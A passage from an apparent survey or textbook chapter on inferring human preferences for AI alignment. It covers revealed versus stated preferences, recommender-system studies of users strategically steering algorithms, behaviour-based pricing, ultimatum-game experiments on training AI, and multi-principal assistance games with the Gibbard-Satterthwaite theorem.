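Now stopping looks like a loss, and the user keeps scrolling. The request was sincere, the scrolling was deliberate, and the value the user placed on entertainment and on rest never changed. Beshears and colleagues say that such a person has two competing sets of revealed preferences. If offered a lock on Sunday that would close the app at eleven, the user would accept it, but at eleven they would pay to have it removed. An analyst needs a further assumption to decide which choice should count.

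In other cases, behaviour becomes a more reliable guide to preferences as people gain experience. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each fee they pay makes them a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Beshears and colleagues conclude that the early fees were mistakes and that analysts should give more weight to what people do once they have experience. That advice won't help much with the scroller, who already has hundreds of nights of experience.

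### A model of inconsistent preferences

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens when a platform tries to make its users happy but can see only their behaviour. They set aside advertising revenue, which may be why some platforms recommend whatever keeps people scrolling. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might refill the bowl even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

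In this model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. Each post has probability p of appealing to system 1, and if it does, the user automatically continues to the next post. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

While system 2 is interested, each post is worth v to it on average. Reading a post also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth W. After each post, system 2 stays interested with probability q, so its interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average. After that, the user gains nothing from reading but can't leave until a post fails to appeal to system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average. This gives

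average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Both formulas apply only if the value is at least zero, because otherwise system 2 doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Raising p makes visits longer and less valuable.

For example, let v be 1.5, W be 1 and q be 0.9. System 2 is then interested for 10 posts on average and gains 0.5 from each, or 5 in total. The results for different values of p are:

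| Moreishness (p) | Average posts per visit | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stops visiting) | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its posts more moreish, visits would lengthen from 10 posts to 15, and then users would quit the platform. Before they quit, the company might take the longer visits as a sign that users were happier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

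The platform can't avoid this by watching visits more closely. It could also have lengthened them from 10 posts to 14 by finding content that held system 2's interest for longer, while p stayed at zero. A visit would then be worth 7 to the user instead of 1, but the average length would be the same in both cases.

Moreish content isn't always bad in the model, because posts that appeal to impulse may also be better posts. Suppose that v rises with p, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 1.9 as p approaches 1. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, the value of a visit increases from 5 to 6. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Visits get longer throughout, so longer visits would be a good sign up to a point, but the platform couldn't tell from visit length where that point was.

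In the model, a user's decision to return to the app is more informative because System 2 makes it. A user who keeps coming back must expect to gain something overall. Returning doesn't show how much they gain, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine behaviour with other data, even a small amount.

These conclusions depend on treating system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, so the value of a visit excludes whatever system 1 gets from a post. This is reasonable for someone who has asked for help to stop scrolling, but it would be harder to defend for someone who enjoys wasting an evening and has never complained about it.

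### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in the United States over two weeks in February 2023 to measure a gap between what people say they want and what they do (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. Participants installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

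Participants rated the algorithm's choices higher overall, but by only 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm served users' revealed preferences but not their stated ones, especially on politics.

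They also built a new feed for each participant from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty rated, that the participant most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. People who say what they want to see may ask for a calmer feed that still agrees with them.

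The audit has limits. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, around half of which the algorithm had selected. They compared participants' answers with the algorithm's predictions, not with participants' actual clicks. So a low rating for a political tweet could mean that the person would have read it and regretted it, or that the algorithm's prediction was wrong. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that they like angry tweets. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely have users' answers to such questions, which is one reason engagement remains the main basis for ranking.

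### Gabriel's objections and possible replies

Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences are a good alignment target, even when an AI has inferred them correctly, partly because people prefer some things that harm them. They may not know about the harm, or they may be addicted, give too little weight to the future or want to hurt themselves.

A defender of revealed preferences can reply that other behaviour often corrects a misleading impression. Beshears and colleagues cite figures from 2002 in which 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the past year before starting again. Those attempts are behaviour too, but a system that gives more weight to a failed attempt than to the next thousand cigarettes needs a standard for deciding which actions count, and behaviour doesn't supply one. A defender might say instead that people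 are entitled to make bad choices. This is a serious argument against an AI that overrides people for their own good, but it gives less support to revealed preferences, since respecting the scroller's right to choose could just as well mean doing what they asked.

Gabriel's next objection is that people have preferences about how others behave. Some people disapprove of their neighbours' sexuality or private lives, and some want to see others fail. An AI that counted these preferences automatically could make the neighbours less free or less happy. Counting only what people want for their own lives would exclude these preferences, but it would also exclude a father's wish for his daughter to recover from an illness. The rule would also be difficult to apply to behaviour, because someone who reports a post as offensive may want to avoid seeing such posts or may want nobody to see them. A better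 reply is to let the AI act on preferences about other people only within moral limits that the designers set separately. Gabriel favours combining targets in roughly this way, but a defender of revealed preferences who accepts it concedes that they can't be the whole target.

His last objection is that preferences adapt to circumstances. He quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who said that people who have had little opportunity and hope may come to accept deprivation more easily than others. Suppose someone has stopped applying for well-paid jobs after years of rejection. A recruitment service that learns from their applications will show them only badly paid ones. If the service tested this by showing them some better jobs and they applied, it would learn that their earlier choices had reflected a lack of options. If they didn't apply, it still wouldn't know whether they were content or had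 given up. Asking might not help, since people who have lowered their hopes may sincerely say that they want nothing more. Gabriel accepts this, and warns that an AI that acts on both preferences and expressed intentions could still be acting on the effects of entrenched discrimination.

Recommendation systems can also create the circumstances that people adapt to. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's preferences from one that has shaped them. Someone whose feed has shown them only short clips for three years may stop choosing anything longer, and may not say that they miss it.

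### The case against stated intentions

Gabriel points out that intentions may also be irrational, misinformed or unethical, even when the person expresses them clearly. In surveys that Beshears and colleagues cite, American workers on average thought that shares in their own employer were less risky than a diversified fund. An employee with this belief might ask an AI to put all their retirement savings into their employer's shares, and doing so would be a serious mistake even if the AI understood the request perfectly.

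Malicious intentions are a harder problem, because understanding them better doesn't help. If a man asks an assistant to find where his former partner has moved so that he can frighten her, a system that understands his intention will do more damage than one that takes his words literally and gets confused. Revealed preferences have the same problem, as the objection about other people's conduct shows. Under either target, designers need to give the AI some other reason to refuse.

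Intentions are also incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes them as parts of larger plans that people fill in as they go. The user who asked for help with scrolling probably hadn't decided what should happen if their sister sent a worrying message at a quarter past eleven. The assistant has to fill that gap, and could sensibly do so by looking at how quickly the user normally answers their sister. So an AI that aims to follow stated intentions will often need to look at behaviour to work out what those intentions are.

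Statements can also be poor predictions of behaviour. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of these said they planned to increase their contributions within two months, and almost none did. These figures fit two explanations. An economist who trusts behaviour could say that the employees never much wanted to save more. Or they may have wanted to but put off the paperwork, in which case an assistant that filled in the forms would have helped them. Beshears and colleagues treat statements as one source of evidence among several. They suggest that asking people how sure they are of a choice may show when their behaviour is a bad guide to what they want, because people who chose cheap index funds were more confident than people who chose expensive ones.

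### Reasons behind choices

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), Sen accepted that behaviour is a major source of information about preferences but denied that it is the only one. One of his arguments uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. Both may stay silent because they believe in not letting the other down. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices will wrongly conclude that each prefers the outcome of staying silent, when each would prefer a shorter sentence but is following a rule.

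Sen later gave a more everyday example. A polite guest takes an apple from a fruit bowl that holds two, but takes nothing when the bowl holds only one. The guest likes apples in both cases. But revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, judges consistency by choices alone. If we describe the options simply as an apple or nothing, the guest's choices contradict each other. They make sense once we know the guest is following a rule against taking the last apple, which the guest could easily explain.

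Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, extend this criticism to preference learning in general. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference on its own contains very little information beyond which option ranks higher. Without the reason, a system can't tell how the preference should carry over to new options. If the scroller wants to sleep early because of an exam on Friday, the reminders should end on Friday, but if the reason is a heart condition, they should continue. An assistant that learned only that the scroller prefers sleep to scrolling would have to guess when to stop the reminders.

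They also argue that people sometimes have no preference to reveal. Their example is someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may be unable to say that either is better, and may not consider them equally good. If circumstances force a decision, an observer may infer a ranking that never existed. A survey that demands an answer would produce the same false result, but in a conversation the person could say that they can't decide.

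Statements do better than behaviour on both counts, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't conclude that an AI should simply do what people say. They think learning a reward function is acceptable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. For an assistant that helps someone over months or years, they instead propose the standard of a good assistant as the target. The people affected would negotiate what that standard requires.

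A good human assistant would probably bring up the dismissed reminders with the scroller at breakfast, before either abandoning them or locking the phone. An advantage of this proposal is that nobody has to decide which of the user's two wishes is the real one. But the standard would still have to specify how long an assistant should keep reminding someone who ignores it, and people will disagree about that. The assistant would also need evidence about what the user is trying to achieve, and most of that evidence would again be what the user says and does.

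### Why a gap doesn't explain itself

Suppose that the assistant's records contain the request from Sunday and three nights of scrolling, and nothing else. At least four explanations fit.

- Weakness of will: the user wanted to stop and gave in each night, like the person who gives the future half its weight.
- Politeness: the user's partner had complained about the scrolling and was in the room on Sunday, so the user made a request they didn't mean.
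- Error: the user thought that dismissing the reminder would make it come back in ten minutes, and lost track of time when it didn't.
- Manipulation: the user does want to sleep, and was asleep by five past eleven. They had left the phone playing a friend's videos so that the platform would recommend them to more people.

Each explanation calls for a different response. The assistant should be firmer with the weak-willed user, leave the polite one alone, and change the button for the one who made an error. With the manipulator, the assistant can keep the reminders, but the platform should ignore the three nights of viewing when choosing recommendations. A rule that always trusts behaviour over words will misread the manipulator, who meant the request but faked the viewing. Always trusting words over behaviour fails with the polite user, whose request was insincere and whose scrolling showed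 what they wanted.

Asking the user in the morning would help identify the error, because they would probably complain about the button. It would be less useful for telling the other three cases apart. The weak-willed user and the manipulator would both truthfully say that they still want to sleep earlier, and the polite user might say the same if their partner was at breakfast.

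## How one person steers a system that learns from them

To steer a system, a person has to guess what it will do with each of their actions. Cen and colleagues built these guesses into a model and used it to design an experiment that could detect strategic behaviour without information about anyone's tastes.

### Beliefs and horizons

In the model, a listener goes through T rounds. In round t, the app recommends an item, Zₜ. The listener responds with a behaviour, Bₜ, such as playing fifty seconds and pressing "like", and gets a payoff of U(Zₜ, Bₜ). The naive listener maximises U(Zₜ, Bₜ) in each round separately, while the strategic listener maximises the expected value of

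U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T).

Later items depend on earlier behaviour, so the listener needs a belief about the algorithm to work out this sum. They also need to know T, the number of rounds, whereas the naive listener needs neither T nor a belief about the algorithm.

The guilty-pleasure song gains the listener 1 now and loses them 0.3 for each similar song that follows. A strategic listener with ten songs to go skips it. If they have time for only three more songs before they get off the bus, they would lose 0.9 later, so they play it. With four more songs they would lose 1.2, so they skip it. A listener who believes the app learns only from the "like" button plays the song however long the journey is, without pressing the button. A naive listener plays it in all of these cases.

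Researchers can therefore look for strategic behaviour by changing what people believe about the algorithm, or whether they expect to receive recommendations later. If researchers assign these changes at random, the groups should have similar tastes on average, so a difference in behaviour must come from something other than taste.

### The music player experiment

Cen and colleagues built their own music player and recruited 750 people online. They removed 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extremely unusual, which left 657. Each participant had two five-minute sessions in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart each song, or jump ahead in it. The player picked songs at random from a collection of popular music in 16 genres, so nothing participants did affected which songs it picked during the sessions, although some thought it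 would affect what they heard afterwards.

The researchers split participants into six groups by varying what they told them at two points. At the start, they told about half the participants that the player was learning their tastes and would recommend songs to them at the end, and told the others that the study was about what music people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and told the rest nothing about how it learned.

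Participants told that likes and dislikes counted used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time counted. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, but these averages put it closer to 1.8. The first group used the buttons about 2.9 more times than participants who received no information, and the second group used them about 3.0 fewer times.

Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked 6.9 more times on other controls, such as pause. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants gave up some enjoyment to sort through songs quickly and give the algorithm more feedback.

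Participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted, a problem known as an experimenter demand effect. Telling people that an algorithm tracks their use of the "like" button comes close to asking them to press it. Cen and colleagues reply that participants also changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned to them. Those who heard about listening time used the "like" and "dislike" buttons less, and those who expected recommendations clicked more on the other controls. Each participant also saw only one description of the study's purpose, which would have made the comparison hard to guess. The researchers add that, among participants who expected recommendations, those under 35 mainly skipped faster, while older ones mainly clicked more. The age argument is weaker because only the difference in fast skipping was statistically significant.

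One result doesn't fit the model well. If people press "like" to get better recommendations, learning that likes count should matter most to those who expect recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people already assume, from using other music apps, that likes matter most. Some participants may also have followed the information out of habit or helpfulness. The better evidence that people look ahead is therefore the comparison between those who did and didn't expect recommendations, although people may also take more interest in a music player when they hear that it is learning about them. But, as the model would predict, people who used music apps more than once a week, and so probably cared more about good recommendations, increased their likes and dislikes more (by 4.7, compared with 1.5 for the others).

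The experiment measured averages, so it can't show how many people were strategic. The researchers therefore also asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47 per cent clearly described strategic behaviour on the platforms they normally used, 28 per cent described none, and the other answers were unclear. These percentages are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and its results varied a lot between them. A separate survey about TikTok, the short-video platform, found that nearly 60 per cent of respondents deliberately shaped their feeds. Both surveys recruited people who take online studies for money, and they may know more about algorithms than most people do. Still, the results are further evidence against the expectation in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* that few users are strategic.

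Cen and colleagues didn't test whether any of this got people better recommendations, but they point out that it could mislead a company. If a company tries a new algorithm and finds that users press "like" more often, it may conclude that they prefer the new recommendations. But the users may dislike most of them and be pressing "like" on the few good ones to get the algorithm to change.

### When the person and the system want the same thing

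One participant in the music study hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs up because they loved the band and punk music in general. Like skipping a guilty pleasure, the thumbs up misrepresented their opinion of one song, but it was a sensible way to ask for more punk from a player that had no button for genres.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives an example in which this kind of behaviour helps both the viewer and the platform. The platform eventually settles on one picture of what a viewer likes and recommends videos to match. The viewer enjoys a few comedy videos that are unlike the rest of what they watch, but if they click on these, the platform settles on a worse picture. A strategic viewer gives up the comedy videos and gets better recommendations for as long as they use the platform, and the platform earns more.

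If a platform does better whenever its user does better, anything the user does to raise their own total payoff also raises the platform's. Such a user has no reason to want the platform to be wrong about them. They send a false signal about one item because the platform can't receive the true, more complicated message, for example that they like a song but don't want ten more like it.

This suggests that we can distinguish teaching from manipulation by asking whether someone would press a button that told the system exactly what they prefer, if the system then acted on it as usual. The listener with the guilty pleasure and the Blink-182 hater would press it, but someone who gains from the system's mistake would not. Another participant said that on YouTube they like things they dislike, dislike things they like, and leave unwanted videos playing in an empty room, so that the algorithm won't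 know exactly what they want. They would probably avoid the button too, even though they only wanted a more varied feed for themselves.

### Exaggerating differences from other people

Even when the platform and each user want the same thing, strategic behaviour can leave users worse off if the platform learns about each person by comparing them with others. This is the main result of *Recommending to Strategic Users*, by Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), who also ran the TikTok survey. Their model resembles an assistance game with many people. The platform first chooses a rule for turning behaviour into recommendations, and users know the rule. Each new user then has a short "cold start", when the platform shows them a mixture of content because it has little information about them. After that, it recommends one kind of content.

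The main example has a majority and a minority of users, and three kinds of content. Suppose these are videos of football, dogs and hiking. Majority users like all the football videos, 90% of the dog videos and none of the hiking videos. Minority users like none of the football videos, 90% of the dog videos and 90% of the hiking videos. Watching a video is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't. Later recommendations matter twice as much as the cold start.

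The platform assumes that what users watch reflects what they like. Haupt and colleagues describe an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody can gain by changing their own behaviour) where minority users watch no dog videos. The platform then treats watching dog videos as a sign that a user belongs to the majority. It recommends hiking to anyone who has watched a hiking video or nothing, and football to everyone else.

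Now suppose that one minority user watches what they like. The cold start is so short that they watch an average of only 0.3 dog videos and 0.3 hiking videos. There is about a 19 per cent chance that they watch at least one dog video and no hiking video, in which case the platform will show them football. Hiking recommendations would have been worth 1.8 to them, so this risk lowers their expected enjoyment by about 0.35. Avoiding dog videos lowers it by only 0.3, so they are better off avoiding them.

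The platform infers that minority users dislike dog videos because they never watch any, and they never watch any because of what the platform would infer if they did. If every minority user watched honestly, the platform would learn that nearly everyone likes dog videos, and could recommend them to anyone it wasn't sure about. A minority user could then enjoy dog videos at first and would later be recommended either hiking or dog videos, which they like equally. Each minority user would be better off by at least 0.3. Haupt and colleagues prove a more general version for two groups, in which a user does at least as well if the other members of their group stop distorting their behaviour.

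They also claim that minority users in this equilibrium watch every hiking video, including the ones they dislike. One respondent in their survey behaved similarly, taking care to watch videos in the "correct" category to the end even when they weren't interested. But the hiking example doesn't support the claim. Anyone who avoids football and dogs already gets hiking recommendations, so watching a hiking video they dislike only makes them worse off.

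Users with minority tastes can get poor recommendations even when they behave honestly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* shows that if a platform explores too little, it learns mostly about popular tastes and recommends popular items to minority users who don't like them. These users have a good reason to make their tastes more obvious.

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes that a platform could make:

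- It could assume that the minority is somewhat larger than the data suggest. Minority users would then need to do less to prove that they belong to it.
- It could promise that watching mainstream content won't affect recommendations, as if the app switched to a private mode whenever a dog video came on.
- It could choose the first videos more carefully, so that they tell it more about the user and the user is more likely to enjoy them.

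The promise is the most direct remedy because it removes the reason to avoid dog videos. It works only if users believe it, and people who have spent years being careful around algorithms may not. In principle, a platform could also predict users' strategic behaviour and choose its rule accordingly. Haupt and colleagues prove that this would do at least as well overall as assuming that behaviour reflects true preferences. But the platform would need to know how common each set of true preferences is, and most of its data come from people who may already be acting strategically.

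They suggest relying more on explicit feedback, such as a button to see less of something, so that users don't have to skip videos they enjoy to get good recommendations. This should help when a user and a platform want the same thing. It helps less if the platform reads a press too literally, as with the thumbs up for the Blink-182 song, and not at all if the user wants to mislead it, because false feedback is as easy to give as true feedback.

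### How far ahead a user has to look

Platforms often have different goals from their users, such as increasing time on the site. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what it takes for a user to steer such a platform when the user's preferences are also inconsistent, like the late-night scroller's. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open an item and system 1 decides how long the user stays. The platform tries to maximise the total time.

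Suppose a platform offers two kinds of item, gossip and documentaries. Gossip is worth 8 to the user each time they open it and keeps them for 30 minutes. A documentary is worth 10 and keeps them for 10 minutes. If the user opens everything, the platform will recommend gossip. To make documentaries the better choice for the platform, the user has to open gossip less than one time in three, because 30 minutes multiplied by one third is 10 minutes.

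The platform starts with a guess based on what most people do. If enough people share the user's tastes, it may recommend documentaries from the beginning. Steering is harder if most people like gossip, because the platform then opens with gossip and the user has to show that they are different. The clearest way is to refuse the gossip. The user gets nothing from that first recommendation, but the platform recommends documentaries from then on.

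Whether this is worthwhile depends on the user's discount factor, γ. A reward in the next round counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Opening gossip every time is worth 8/(1 − γ) in total, and refusing once and then watching documentaries is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali converts this into an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds the user takes into account. The general condition is

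horizon > value of the rewarding item ÷ (value of the rewarding item − value of the tempting item).

With values of 10 and 8, the user has to look more than 5 rounds ahead to skip the gossip. Otherwise they open it, and the platform keeps recommending it. Their behaviour then looks exactly like that of someone who prefers gossip.

Shirali then adds a button that the user can press, at a small cost, to show that they don't want an item. The user no longer has to refuse all gossip to make the point. They can press the button and still open gossip almost one time in three, so getting the message across costs them less. If pressing the button costs 0.5, the required horizons are:

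| Value of gossip (documentaries are worth 10) | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 9.5 | 20 | 14.7 |

The required horizon grows quickly as the two items become closer in value, but the user also has less to gain from steering. When gossip is worth 9.5, a user who fails to steer the platform loses only 0.5 per round. The cases in the middle are more worrying, because the loss is noticeable but an impatient user still won't act. The button helps by giving the user a separate way to send the message. Pressing it lowers the user's payoff, and making that loss smaller would shorten the horizon further.

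These theoretical results assume that users know exactly how much value they will get from each item, and that the platform knows how each kind of user behaves. Real users have to discover both what they enjoy and what the algorithm responds to, which probably makes steering harder than the formula suggests.

Shirali's user and platform have different goals, but the user isn't manipulating anyone. The user refuses gossip to show the platform that they prefer documentaries, which is true. They would tell the platform their exact preferences if they could, and refusing gossip in effect does that. So a conflict of goals leads to manipulation only if the person is also better off when the system gets their preferences wrong.

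### A buyer who refuses a bargain

Prices can put a buyer in this position. Suppose an online shop sells a monthly box of coffee that is worth 10 to one buyer, and this month's price is 8. The shop sets each customer's next price based on their past purchases. If the buyer pays 8, the shop infers that they value the coffee highly and charges them 10 next month. If they refuse, it infers that they value it less and charges them 5.

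| | Gain this month | Gain next month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 2 |
| Refuse at 8 | 0 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 5 |

A naive buyer takes the coffee at 8, while a strategic one refuses and goes without for a month so that the shop will wrongly conclude the coffee is worth less than 8 to them. The strategic buyer would never press a button that told the shop exactly what the coffee is worth to them, since the shop would then charge them 10. If the coffee costs the shop nothing to supply, the shop earns 18 from the naive buyer over the two months and 5 from the strategic one. Misleading the shop gains the buyer 3 and loses the shop 13, and the difference of 10 is the value of the box of coffee the buyer went without.

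Economists call the shop's policy behaviour-based pricing. They have also studied the related "ratchet effect", in which an employer sets a harder target for a worker who does well, so the worker learns to hold back. In both cases, doing what is best in the short term reveals information that is later used against the person.

A shop that knows about such buyers can adapt, but it may still lose. Suppose it has 100 customers, of whom 60 value a box of coffee at 10 and 40 value it at 5. If everyone behaved naively, a shop that kept purchase records would sell 60 boxes at 8 in the first month, then 60 at 10 and 40 at 5 in the second, for a total of 1,280. A shop that ignored the records could charge everyone 10 in both months and earn 1,200, so keeping records would be slightly better if customers were naive.

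But if all 60 high-value customers refuse in the first month, a shop that trusts its records sells 100 boxes at 5 in the second month and earns only 500. Once the shop realises that high-value customers are refusing too, it may start charging 10 to some of the people who refused. This makes refusing riskier, so some high-value customers go back to buying at 8.

In one equilibrium, 40 of the 60 high-value customers refuse. Half of the people who refused are then high-value and half are low-value, so the shop earns the same on average whether it charges them 10 or 5. If it charges 40 per cent of them the lower price, a high-value customer can expect to gain 0.4 × 5 = 2 by refusing, the same as by buying. The shop now earns 760. It would have earned more by promising at the start to ignore purchase records, if customers believed the promise. This is like the promise to ignore dog videos, except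 that here the company benefits most.

Buyers can also hide a purchase instead of going without. Many participants in the music study used private browsing to stop platforms from learning about them. If the coffee buyer could buy at 8 through a guest account while their own account showed a refusal, they would gain 2 this month and 5 the next.

### Changing behaviour to train an AI for others

The coffee buyer acts out of self-interest, but people may also change their behaviour because they care about what an AI learns, even if they will never meet it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of this using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Someone who cares only about money should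 accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 217 people each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a picture of a webcam as a reminder. These participants rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did, but the two groups treated higher offers about the same.

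Those participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. So in a second experiment, with 339 people, the researchers told one group that only other people would face the AI they were training. That group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and the researchers found no statistical difference between it and a group whose members trained an AI they would face themselves. Both groups were also more likely than the control group to reject $4 offers, which hadn't happened in the first experiment.

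Treiman and colleagues think that people want AI to be fair even when they gain nothing from it. But they also consider that participants may have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return. The stakes were also very small. Participants received 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer put 15 cents at risk. They might behave differently if fairness cost them a week's wages. The picture of a webcam may also have made participants feel watched, which could have changed their behaviour whether or not they cared about the AI.

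Whether these rejections teach the AI or manipulate it depends on what it is supposed to learn. If it is learning how people want it to divide money, a rejected $3 offer is a useful lesson in fairness. If it is learning the lowest offer each person will accept, the rejection can mislead it, because the control group suggests that some of these people would normally have taken the $3. A participant who gained a reputation for toughness this way would be in much the same position as the coffee buyer. The researchers didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what their answers would teach it, as people usually do on real platforms.

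According to an article from WashU, the researchers' university, the 2024 paper also found that participants who had been training an AI kept playing in the new way even after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained anything. This is a problem for the test of asking whether someone would act the same way if they were sure no system would learn from it. These participants did, even though they had originally changed their behaviour because an AI was learning from it. A company that turned off learning for a month to find out what its users really prefer might just record the habits they had formed while it was on.

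## How several people compete through their demonstrations

Participants in the ultimatum game changed their behaviour to influence how an AI would treat other people. When an AI learns from several people and serves them all, they may try to push it in opposite directions.

In an assistance game with one person, the person and the robot receive the same reward, so the person gains nothing by misleading it. Adding a second person to the office-supplies game changes this. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.7 to the first person and 0.3 to the second, while a staple is worth 0.3 to the first and 0.7 to the second. The robot can again make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, and both people benefit from everything it makes. Ninety paperclips are worth 63 to the first person and 27 to the second, or 90 in total. Fifty of each is worth 50 to each person, or 100 in total, so a robot that maximises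 the total makes 50 of each.

But if the first person convinces the robot that a paperclip is worth 0.95 to them, the robot will estimate the total value of 90 paperclips at 112.5 and make those instead. The first person gains 13 and the second loses 23. The robot still tries to maximise the total, but each person cares only about their own part, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested extending their model to groups of people with competing objectives, and Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. A principal is a person on whose behalf the AI acts. Each principal in these games has a private reward function, and the designer chooses how to combine these functions, for example by adding up everyone's rewards or by considering only the worst-off person's.

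A common argument for adding up people's preferences relies on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If the people and the AI all maximise expected utility, and the AI prefers whatever all the people prefer, then the AI must in effect maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs. They think it is far less obvious what it means to assist several people with conflicting values than to assist one. The theorem also takes people's true preferences as given, whereas an AI has to infer them from the behaviour of people who may gain by misleading it.

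### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

Voters can face the same temptation to misstate their preferences. Suppose five flatmates vote on what their kitchen robot will bake for all of them. Two vote for brownies and two for carrot cake. The fifth values apple pie at 0.6, brownies at 0.4 and carrot cake at 0. If the fifth flatmate votes honestly for apple pie, the other two options tie and the flatmates toss a coin, which gives the fifth an expected value of half of 0.4, or 0.2. If the fifth votes for brownies instead, brownies win and the fifth gets 0.4.

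Economists call a voting rule strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting their preferences. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that hardly any rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance are strategyproof. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one voter always determines the winner or a voter can sometimes do better by lying. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations come up.

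In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that any deterministic voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either lets one voter decide the outcome or can sometimes be manipulated by a voter who misreports their preferences. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives this from a more general result about "game forms", which are rules that turn people's actions into an outcome. The actions can be anything, so the general result can also apply to demonstrations and labellers' comparisons.

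The 1973 theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance, such as the flatmates' coin toss. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) shows that the only strategyproof rules of this kind are random mixtures of rules that let just one person affect the outcome and rules that allow just two outcomes. For example, the flatmates could draw a name from a hat and have the robot bake that person's favourite. Nobody would have a reason to lie, because each person's answer matters only if their name is drawn.

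Drawing names is fair in one sense, but it never produces a compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Drawing a name always picks one person's favourite, which has a total value of 0.6, even though the middle option has a total value of 0.8.

### From ballots to demonstrations

Fickinger and colleagues treat each person's demonstration as a vote. The robot watches everyone, infers what they want, and then acts, so its method of inference and planning plays the part of the voting rule. One difference is that a ballot paper is worth nothing to the voter, whereas someone who demonstrates a task may enjoy the result. They represent this with a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

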